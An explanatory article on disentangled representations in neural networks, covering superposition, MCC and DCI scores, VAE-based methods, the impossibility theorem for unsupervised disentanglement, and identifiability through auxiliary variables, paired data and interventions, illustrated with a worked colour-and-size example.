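# Disentangled representations in neural networks and reading out learned concepts directly

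## What does it mean to read a concept out of a network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers that connect one layer to the next, until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the rules for those numbers by hand. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside the trained network stand for. In the simplest case, they hope a person could look at one number and learn that a sentence is in the past tense, or that the object in a picture is red.

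### Units, directions and nonlinear patterns

For each input, a layer computes a fixed-length list of numbers, called its activation. This list can be treated as a vector, or a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, the 4,096 numbers that a layer of a mid-sized language model computes fix a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Each axis is a unit, and a unit in the network's own hidden layers is a neuron. The network's representation is the way its activations encode information about its inputs.

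A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise. It is easiest to find when a single unit's activation rises and falls with it. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) call this local coding and contrast it with distributed coding, where a pattern across many neurons carries the concept. In the simplest distributed case, the concept lies along a direction, so a weighted sum of the units gives its value. To illustrate this, Klindt and colleagues took an image network's activation for a pink ball, subtracted its activation for a ball, and added the difference to its activation for an elephant. The result was close to the activation for a pink elephant, so "pink" behaved like a direction that can be added to other concepts. Directions are also convenient for the network because a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the layer before it,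 so it can pick out a direction in one step (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*).

Some concepts don't fit either treatment. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, trained several models on pictures of a teapot turned through a full circle. The start and end of the turn give the same picture but would sit at opposite ends of any single number line. Several of the learned units looked like the sine and cosine of the angle. The angle can be fully recovered from such units, but only with a nonlinear calculation, not a weighted sum.

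According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The concepts therefore interfere with one another, but only slightly when few of them occur in the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two yes-or-no concepts share one unit. One concept pushes the unit to +1 and the other pushes it to −1. A rule that reads positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second is wrong only when both occur together. If each concept occurs independently in 5% of inputs, this rule accounts for about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear readout, which uses a weighted sum, accounts for only half, however rare the concepts are, so a failed linear readout is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

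### Factors of variation

To judge whether a reading is right, researchers usually compare it with the underlying quantities that generated the data. This standard comes from *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), which calls these quantities factors of variation. In an image, they include the light sources and the shapes and materials of objects. These factors interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. Bengio and colleagues wanted representations that disentangle the factors, and they distinguished this aim from the older one of invariance. An invariant representation discards whatever does not matter for the task, such as the lighting, whereas a disentangled one stores the lighting separately from the other factors, because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need.

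Researchers have never settled on one definition of "disentangled". *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) bases its definition on changes in the world, such as an object on a grid moving sideways, moving up or down, or changing colour. Each of these changes leaves the other two properties alone. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents within the activation space), each affected by only one kind of change. The three axes of rotation have to share a subspace, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order.

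Higgins and colleagues do not require the subspaces to line up with the units, but in Eastwood and Williams's ideal, each unit follows one factor and only one unit carries each factor. Anyone who wants to label a unit and trust the label needs this stricter version.

### Colour and size, stored two ways

Suppose that every picture in a collection shows one object, and that the objects differ only in colour, on a scale from blue to red, and in size. The two factors are independent. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a colour of +1 is fairly red and a size of −1 is fairly small. A layer with two units, u₁ and u₂, can store them in an aligned code:

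u₁ = colour, u₂ = size

It can also store them in a code rotated by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (colour − size)/√2, u₂ = (colour + size)/√2

For a large red object, with both factors at +1, the aligned code gives (1, 1) and the rotated code gives (0, 1.41). For a small blue object, with both factors at −1, they give (−1, −1) and (0, −1.41). In the rotated code, u₁ is 0 for both objects, so you can't tell them apart from u₁ alone.

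Anyone who knows that colour is (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and size is (u₂ − u₁)/√2 can still recover both factors exactly. Colour and size still lie along directions at right angles to each other, but those directions no longer line up with the units. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree picture to discuss polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Both neurons of the rotated code are polysemantic, yet the code contains no superposition, since its directions do not overlap. The rotated code counts as disentangled under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, but it is as entangled as a code can be under the unit-by-unit definition.

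### Scoring a code

Two families of scores measure this difference. Both need data with known true factors, so researchers usually use synthetic data.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single units track single factors. In its current form, described in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026), one computes the absolute correlation between every factor and every unit, pairs each factor with a different unit so that the total correlation is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs. Reordering or rescaling the units leaves the score unchanged, as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) notes. This makes the MCC a natural test of whether a representation is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to such changes. The aligned code scores 1. In the rotated code every unit correlates with every factor at 1/√2,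 so the MCC is 0.71. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead take the best unit for each concept without one-to-one pairing, so one unit can be matched to two concepts.

Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, or DCI for short. The procedure starts by training a reader to predict each factor from all the units together and noting how much the prediction relies on each unit. For a linear reader, the size of a unit's weight measures its importance. For each factor, one then rescales the importances of the units so that they add up to 1. The three scores follow from the resulting table:

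- Disentanglement is about one unit at a time. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of unit i's importance that goes to factor j. The unit's score is Dᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they spread, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. The overall score averages the units, weighted by their importance.
- Completeness applies the same formula to one factor at a time, with the number of units as the base, and measures whether a single unit carries the factor.
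- Informativeness measures how well the reader predicts the factors at all. Eastwood and Williams reported it as an error; Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned it round so that 1 is the best value.

In the aligned code, predicting colour takes only u₁ and predicting size takes only u₂. The shares are 1 and 0, their entropy is 0, and disentanglement is 1. In the rotated code, both predictions lean equally on both units. The shares are ½ and ½, the entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1, and disentanglement is 1 − 1 = 0. Informativeness is 1 for both codes. Smaller rotations fall in between, though the scores fall at very different speeds:

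| Rotation | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 45° (rotated) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A code that is 10 degrees off looks nearly perfect by its MCC and poor by its disentanglement, so a score of either kind is hard to interpret without the other. Eastwood and colleagues tested the extreme case on photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. They mixed the true factor values almost evenly across the units and trained neural-network readers on the mixed code. Disentanglement was 0.13, near its theoretical value of 0, while informativeness was 1.0. The mixed code also scored perfectly on explicitness, a measure they added that is high when a very simple reader is enough to recover the factors.

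Both families of scores can mislead, especially the MCC. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores on codes constructed for the purpose, so that every error came from the score. Some errors arise when the factors are correlated. If large objects also tend to be red, a unit that mixes colour and size will track both rather well, and the paper proved that the MCC of a typical mixed code rises towards 1 as the correlation does. In the colour-and-size example, changing only the collection of pictures, from one where the factors are independent to one where they correlate at 0.9, raises the MCC of the code at 30 degrees from 0.87 to 0.94. (The code at exactly 45 degrees is an exception and drops from 0.71 to 0.60.)

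The MCC can also be high by chance when there are too few examples for the number of units. Joshi and colleagues computed the MCC on random noise, with half as many units as examples, and got 0.83, because among many units some will match a factor by luck. This can happen with language models, where researchers may have thousands of units and a few hundred labelled sentences. The MCC was also a perfect 1.0 for a code that kept only one of ten factors, because it covers only the pairs that can be formed. And it undervalues codes like the teapot's sine and cosine, in which no single unit is enough to recover the factor.

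### Presence, meaning and use

Someone who reads a concept off an activation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest claim, presence, is that the activation contains information about the concept, so some reader can predict the concept better with the activation than without it. Informativeness measures presence and is the same for the aligned and rotated codes.

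A claim about meaning is stronger because it requires a particular unit's value to follow the concept in its label and nothing else. If we label u₁ "colour", the claim is true of the aligned code but false of the rotated one, where a high value could just as well come from a small object. MCC, disentanglement and completeness all provide evidence about such claims, within the limits that Joshi and colleagues found.

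A further claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that it relies on the concept to produce its output. Suppose the network sorts the objects by size. With the aligned code, its later layers can use only u₂. Deleting u₁, the colour unit, then has no effect on the output, even though u₁ scores perfectly on every measure above. With the rotated code, the same network would compute (u₂ − u₁)/√2 and so depend on both units, even though neither represents size alone. Correlations cannot show whether a network uses a concept, so testing this requires an intervention. One example is steering, which means changing an activation along a chosen direction and observing the output. Steering also reveals mistaken labels. If u₁ in the rotated code were labelled "colour", raising it by 1 to make an object redder would change colour by +0.71 but also size by −0.71.

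Shi and colleagues make the same distinction in more detail, using six levels. At the lowest level, some method of reading the activation predicts the concept better than a guess made without it. At the highest, an account of the network correctly predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build the account. The levels differ widely in practice. Mueller and colleagues found units derived from language models that mostly responded to one concept each, but steering one of these units often shifted several concepts at once.

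### The main routes

Methods for reading concepts differ in which of these claims they most easily support. The most direct method is to look for the concept that each of the network's own neurons responds to. Probing also leaves the trained network unchanged. It trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a named concept from the network's activations, and success shows that information about the concept is present in them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active, is a feature, and people name the features afterwards.

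Other methods change how the network is trained, to make its units readable from the start. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units learn to match concepts that people have named and labelled, and every prediction has to pass through it. Some researchers have tried to build whole language models out of readable units. The most ambitious version trains only on unlabelled examples, in the hope that each unit will come to represent one factor, such as colour or size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this cannot work without further assumptions about both the model and the data, because a code that mixes colour and size can fit the images as well as one that separates them.

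## Can training without labels separate the factors?

The proof by Locatello and colleagues followed about two years of apparently good results from networks trained without labels, nearly all of them versions of the variational autoencoder.

### The variational autoencoder in steps

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Nobody has to label anything, because the picture itself is the right answer. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to the code. For each picture x, training goes through four steps:

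1. The encoder computes two numbers for each unit j of the code, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.
2. The program draws a random number εⱼ from a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ.
3. The decoder turns the noisy code z into a picture.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the quality of the reconstruction minus a penalty, the KL term.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the noisy code for one picture with the prior, a fixed distribution in which every unit independently follows a standard bell curve:

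KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture adds nothing to the KL term, but its value is noise that carries no information about the picture. A unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Raising σ to 0.5 reduces this to 0.8 nats but gives the decoder a less precise value. The KL term therefore penalizes precision. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) treats the term's average as an upper limit on how much information the code can carry.

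Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one thing, the price:

objective = reconstruction − β × KL

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β pushes the units towards independence because the prior's units are independent, so a collection of codes with dependent units can't match it. It also limits how much information the codes can carry. To study what a network encodes under a tight limit, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of some simple shapes and slowly raised the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model encoded only the shape's position, since a misplaced shape gets the most pixels wrong. It began encoding size at about 6 nats, and the shape's identity and rotation later. Because this model started from factors that were already separate, the experiment shows the order in which they become useful to encode, but doesn't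 show that a network would separate them by itself.

### Looking at one unit at a time

Researchers usually inspect a trained code with traversals, a form of steering applied to the decoder. They encode one picture, change a single unit in steps from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and look at the pictures the decoder produces.

To test the method on known factors, Higgins and colleagues made the data set now called dSprites. It has 737,280 small black-and-white pictures of a heart, an oval or a square, in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. With β = 4, one unit moved the shape sideways, another moved it up and down, and a third resized it. Two more units together encoded the rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine, like the units for the teapot. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the informative units mixed at least two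 factors. On pictures of chairs, separate units of a β-VAE controlled the viewing angle, the width and the style of the legs. One traversal produced an armchair on a round office base, a combination that was not in the data.

Higgins and colleagues also devised a disentanglement score. They took pairs of pictures that shared one factor and differed in the rest, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average differences between their codes. The β-VAE scored 99.2% on dSprites and the ordinary VAE 61.6%. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, showed that this test was lenient. They found a β-VAE that ignored rotation altogether and still scored 100%, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination. They were also wary of traversals, because a few from one trained model reveal little about other pictures or training runs,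 and a person has to judge them by eye.

### Penalising dependence alone

A large β also makes reconstructions blurry. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, traced the two effects to different parts of the KL term. Averaged over all the pictures, it splits exactly into three:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part, the mutual information, is the amount of information that the code carries about the picture. Penalising it causes the blur. The last part keeps the overall spread of each unit close to the prior p. The middle part is the total correlation:

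TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and the product is the distribution that results from taking each unit's value from a different random picture. The total correlation is 0 exactly when the units are independent. For two jointly Gaussian units with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 nats at ρ = 0.9.

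Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE both put the extra penalty on total correlation alone. To estimate it, FactorVAE shuffles each unit's values separately across a batch of pictures, then trains a second network to tell the shuffled codes from the real ones. The harder the two are to tell apart, the closer the units are to independence. β-TCVAE estimates total correlation directly from the batch, without a second network.

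Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites, using a stricter score based on which single unit varies least when one factor stays fixed. At about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE averaged 0.82 at its best settings and β-VAE averaged 0.73. On 3D Shapes, a data set of coloured objects in a simple room, the best run of each method scored a perfect 1.00, but over many runs neither reliably separated shape from size.

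Low total correlation does not guarantee that the units separate the factors. Kim and Mnih pointed out that units carrying no information have a total correlation of 0. The rotated code from the colour-and-size example is a harder case because it loses no information. If colour and size independently follow standard bell curves, so do the two units of the rotated code. The original and rotated codes then both have a total correlation of 0, so the penalty is the same for both.

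### Why the pictures cannot settle it

The impossibility theorem starts from a rotational symmetry. If two independent variables u₁ and u₂ each follow a standard bell curve, their joint probability density is proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2). This density depends only on the distance from the centre, so a cloud of such points looks the same after any rotation. If one decoder draws the right picture from the aligned code, a second decoder can take a code rotated by 45 degrees, rotate it back and apply the first decoder. Both decoders generate the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the pictures alone give no basis for choosing between the aligned code and the rotated one.

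This also happens with distributions other than the bell curve. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every output depend on every input (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). One such function stretches each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching.

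Suppose colour and size are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A large red object at (0.84, 0.84) stretches to (1, 1), rotates to (0, 1.41) and ends at (0.50, 0.92). The same steps take a small blue object from (0.16, 0.16) to (0.50, 0.08). The new code is still spread evenly over the square, but its first unit has the same value for both objects.

The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. A particular method could still work on particular data if it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that happens to suit the data. Experiments were needed to show whether the methods of the time had such biases.

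### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods that included β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each strength (a seed fixes the random choices made in training). All the models had ten units and the same architecture, so that differences in the scores would come from the methods, the settings or chance.

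On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. A bad setting with a lucky seed could score higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. No method was consistently best, although some might have done better with penalty strengths other than those fixed in advance.

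This would matter less if people could recognise the good runs without the true factors, which the disentanglement scores require. Locatello and colleagues tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, and found no clear pattern linking them to the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one data set, where labels were available, and using them elsewhere. The table gives how often a model chosen this way did at least as well as one picked at random:

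| | Tested on the same data set | Tested on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same disentanglement score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different disentanglement score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the data set in question. On a new data set, the choice is close to chance, and it selects only a setting, not a good seed. The drop from 80.7% to 62.6% on the same data also shows that the scores rank models differently. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, examines this problem further.

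They also found that as the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the noisy code z generally fell, while that of the means μ generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means themselves. The penalty usually acts on z during training, but people who use the code afterwards read the means, so training can reduce the dependence in z and still leave the readings dependent on one another.

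Locatello and colleagues also tested whether higher disentanglement helped a classifier learn from fewer examples, and found no reliable benefit. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the methods rarely produced well-disentangled models. The study did not test whether the codes were easier for people to interpret.

### Accidental and deliberate biases

Given the theorem, it is odd that a VAE's units ever line up with the factors. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a choice made for ease of programming. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the ideal VAE objective, but in practice the encoder adds noise to each unit independently, which makes the objective depend on the rotation.

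Their example is a decoder that turns two units, x and y, into three pixels:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise in x adds 4² + 3² + 5² = 50 times its variance to the expected squared pixel error, and noise in y adds only 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 times its variance. The total is therefore 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². The KL term in effect fixes the product of σₓ and σᵧ, so the error is lowest when x is encoded precisely and y less precisely. This minimum is 24.5 times the fixed product. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder is adjusted to match, the two multipliers become 30.5 and 22.5. Both units then need similar precision, and the minimum rises to 52.4 times the product.

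Training thus favours codes whose units have very unequal effects on the picture. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, under conditions VAEs usually meet, this pushes the units to change the picture in directions at right angles to one another. Locally, the result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the next at right angles to it, and so on. When the researchers let the encoder add correlated noise, the disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise.

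By the same argument, if colour and size changed the pixels by equal amounts and in directions at right angles, every rotation would give the same loss and the accidental preference would vanish. Even when there is a preference, the directions with the most unequal effects on the pixels need not be the ones a person would name.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) added biases deliberately in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. They limited each unit to ten learned values and applied unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The decoder has to build every picture from this small set of values, which is simplest when each value has one consistent meaning. On four data sets, their average score for how far each unit encodes only one factor was 0.76, against 0.59 for β-VAE. Without the weight decay, their score fell to 0.63.

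The improvement was uneven, with 0.95 on 3D Shapes but 0.61 on photographs of a real robot arm. Hsu and colleagues also worried that the bias may suit the benchmarks too well, because the factors in these data sets, like the units, take a limited number of separate values. They wrote that they had only some intuitions about why the method worked so well.

### When the factors are correlated

So far the factors have been independent, as they are by design in dSprites and most similar data sets, but real factors rarely are. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. People can imagine a short person with very long feet, but a collection of photographs will contain few. A VAE with one unit for each factor and an independent prior would generate such people too often. Träuble and colleagues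 proved that, in this situation, a model can match the distribution of the data only if its code is entangled.

Suppose that colour and size both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. The aligned code then has a total correlation of 0.83 nats. In the entangled code, rotated by 45 degrees, the two units are independent, and after rescaling they fit the prior perfectly. The penalty is therefore lower for the entangled code, whereas it was the same for both codes when the factors were independent.

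Träuble and colleagues tested this in a study of 4,260 models. In one version of 3D Shapes, they made object size correlate with viewing angle. Under strong correlation, one unit typically followed the two factors as they rose together, and another followed the smaller departures from that trend. A score for how hard a pair of factors is to separate averaged 0.38 for size and angle, against 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. The score for size and angle was 0.13 with weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on the other data sets. On dSprites, for example, the strongly correlated pair scored 0.17 and a typical pair 0.13. Disentanglement scores computed over all the factors together did not reveal that the correlated pair was badly mixed.

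The mixed code still held the information. The model they examined closely could rebuild pictures with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and its codes for them extended the existing pattern in an orderly way. This made the mixing fairly easy to undo. A linear regression on the two mixed units, using 100 labelled pictures, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17.

Adding labels does not remove the conflict if training still forces the units to be independent. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026), which is about training with labels, notes that forcing independence on correlated attributes loses information about them. Łazęcka (2026) proved in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that enforcing independence in such cases weakens the link between the units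 and the labelled variables.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still refine the VAE methods. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025), for example, breaks the total correlation of β-TCVAE into further parts. But the best scores now come from newer image generators. Diffusion models learn to make a picture by removing noise in small steps, and flow matching trains a network to move noise towards the data along a continuous path. On MPI3D-toy, a set of synthetic pictures of a robot arm, the method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reached 0.931 on Kim and Mnih's score and 0.710 on DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.410 and 0.300 for the best VAE in the comparison. Its advantage over diffusion methods was smaller.

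According to *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), an established diffusion method called EncDiff still often confuses floor colour, wall colour and object shape in the simple images of 3D Shapes. The paper's own training schedule recovered all the factors in that dataset and reduced the variation between seeds. Lower variation makes it safer to choose a model without labels, but it doesn't show which run succeeded.

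Testing methods have changed less than the models. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the protocol of Locatello and colleagues, with ten units, ten seeds, a range of penalty strengths, and labels used only to compute the scores. Its test pictures are again small renderings of cars and coloured shapes. High scores on such data are real progress, but they are weak evidence of how well a method would work on data whose factors nobody has listed.

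The theorem still stands, and some researchers have responded by dropping independence as the criterion. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses no labels but relies on functional orthogonality, a condition on how the factors act on the data. Roughly, each factor has to change the picture in a direction at right angles to the changes made by the others. Rolínek and colleagues found that VAEs encourage something close to this, although they weren't designed to.

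## What extra information makes the separation unique?

Functional orthogonality is one of several assumptions that avoid the impossibility theorem. Others rely on extra information in the data, such as when each picture was taken or a second picture of the same scene. Such an assumption is useful if it makes the factors identifiable, meaning that every model that fits unlimited data perfectly learns the same code, apart from a known set of changes. A person can read more from the code when that set is smaller.

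### Grades of identifiability

Suppose a process g turns the true factors into a picture, and an encoder f turns the picture into a code. Joshi and colleagues define the grades of identifiability using the combined map h = f∘g from the factors to the code. The factors are identifiable up to a class of maps if h must belong to that class.

| What h can still do | A possible code for colour and size | What a person can read |
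|---|---|---|
| Reorder and rescale | u₁ = −2 × size, u₂ = 0.5 × colour | Each factor from one unit |
| Reorder and bend each factor separately | u₁ = sinh(size), u₂ = tanh(colour) | Each factor from one unit, on a distorted scale |
| Apply any invertible linear map | u₁ = colour − size, u₂ = colour + 3 × size | Each factor from a weighted sum of units |
| Apply any invertible map | Any code that loses nothing | Each factor from some nonlinear calculation |

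Only the first two grades allow reading factors unit by unit. At the linear grade, each factor has to be read as a weighted sum of units, and finding the weights usually takes labelled examples. A layer with 4,096 units requires 4,096 weights for each factor. The last grade guarantees only that the information is present.

### Linear mixing and the bell curve

Independent component analysis (ICA) reaches the strongest grade when the data are a linear mixture of independent factors. It first whitens the mixture, rescaling it until its units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only an unknown rotation. It then searches for the rotation that makes the units as independent as possible. In practice, this often means searching for units whose distributions least resemble a bell curve, because sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities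 themselves.

Suppose that colour and size are each spread evenly over a range. Excess kurtosis is one measure of the difference from a bell curve. It is 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for an even spread. If the code is θ degrees away from the aligned one, each unit has an excess kurtosis of

−1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This gives −1.2 at 0 degrees, −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so the search ends at the aligned code. The order, sign and scale of the recovered factors remain undetermined. The previous section's distorted code for evenly spread factors does not contradict this result, because that code is nonlinear and ICA considers only linear maps.

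At most one factor may be Gaussian (bell-shaped). If two factors are both Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle. No other measure can identify the right angle either, because the whitened cloud of points is perfectly round. ICA can still handle a single Gaussian factor, because once it has found all the others, only one direction at right angles to them is left. With two Gaussian factors, a whole plane is left, and the data can't determine the rotation within it.

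Correlated factors are a problem for both ICA and VAEs. If colour and size have a correlation of 0.9, the best pair of uncorrelated units has an average correlation of only 0.85 with them.

### Why nonlinear mixing needs more

Pictures are nonlinear mixtures of colour, size and position. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that, for nonlinear mixtures, requiring independence barely narrows down the possible separations, because there is a procedure for turning any code into one with independent components.

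One can build two independent units from any mixture of the factors, such as colour + size. The first unit, u₁, is the share of pictures in which this sum is lower. The second, u₂, is the share of pictures with the same sum in which the object is less red. Both units are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and together they determine colour and size exactly, but each depends on both factors. Starting from colour + 2 × size would give a different code whose units are also independent.

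### A variable that changes the factors' distributions

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, restored uniqueness by using a further observed variable u, such as the time or a class label. Their model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, replaces the VAE's fixed prior with one that depends on u:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u)

For each value of u the factors have to be independent, but their distributions can differ from one value to the next.

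Suppose the pictures come from two days. On the first day colour has a variance of 4 and size a variance of 1, and on the second day the variances are swapped. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the two units correlate at 0.6 on the first day and −0.6 on the second. Over both days together the correlation is 0, so we can detect the mixing only if we know which day each picture comes from. In the aligned code, the units are independent on both days.

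With nonlinear mixing, u must take more values. If u controls k properties of each factor's distribution, such as its mean and variance, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u, so two factors with changing means and variances require five. Under some further technical conditions, the factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate curve applied to each. This fails if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, because every day's cloud then has the same round shape, and all the clouds can rotate together without changing the data.

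Khemakhem and colleagues used a neural network to mix five artificial sources whose distributions changed across 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, then tested whether iVAE could recover them. iVAE reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the sources. They designed the data to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the result is evidence that iVAE can work when those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that other data meet them.

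The iVAE proof relies on demanding assumptions. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out, the iVAE prior cannot represent factors that still depend on one another once u is known. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists other requirements, including infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the global optimum. After finding an error, Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the proof covers discrete observations. This matters for language models because text consists of discrete tokens.

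### Pairs that share some factors

Two nearby frames of a video usually differ in only a few factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to make the separation unique, even if nobody says which factors changed.

Suppose a large object turns from red to blue. The aligned code goes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), so one unit stays the same. The code rotated by 45 degrees goes from (0, 1.41) to (−1.41, 0), so both units change. Requiring one unit to stay the same in each before-and-after pair can therefore rule out the rotated code.

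The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that a smooth, invertible process turns them into pictures, and that the number of factors that change within each pair is constant and known. The shared factors must also vary enough across pairs to isolate each factor. For example, if some pairs share only colour and size, and others share only colour and position, colour is the only factor common to both groups. If colour and size always change together, they can stay mixed. When all the conditions hold, the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one separately.

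The practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't need to know how many factors changed. It encodes both pictures and measures how far each unit's noisy value differs between them. Units that differ by less than the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences count as shared, and the method replaces their two values with an average. The rest of the training follows the β-VAE. The table gives median DCI disentanglement on five data sets:

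| Data set | β-VAE | Best of six unsupervised methods | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cars3D | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Pairs also made it easier to choose a model without labels, because runs with lower reconstruction error tended to be better disentangled. The earlier study of unsupervised methods had found no label-free way to identify the better runs.

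The results on photographs are much weaker than those on 3D Shapes. The researchers made the pairs themselves by changing known factors at random, so the pairs fitted the model better than real video would. Performance fell as more factors changed within a pair, and was close to a β-VAE's when the pair shared only one factor.

### Interventions on single factors

Sometimes no pairs exist. A biologist who switches off a gene often has to destroy the cell to measure it, so the same cell can't be measured both before and after. Switching off the gene is an intervention, an outside action that changes one factor without altering how the others arise. The biologist still has two collections of data, one with the intervention and one without. Interventions can separate even correlated factors, which ICA cannot do.

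Suppose that colour and size have a variance of 1 each and correlate at 0.9. Someone then repaints every object at random, keeping the overall spread of colours the same, and the correlation drops to 0. The variance of a unit equal to a × colour + b × size goes from

a² + b² + 1.8ab to a² + b²

It stays the same only if a or b is 0, so only an unmixed unit passes the test. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the variances change from 0.1 and 1.9 to 1 and 1.

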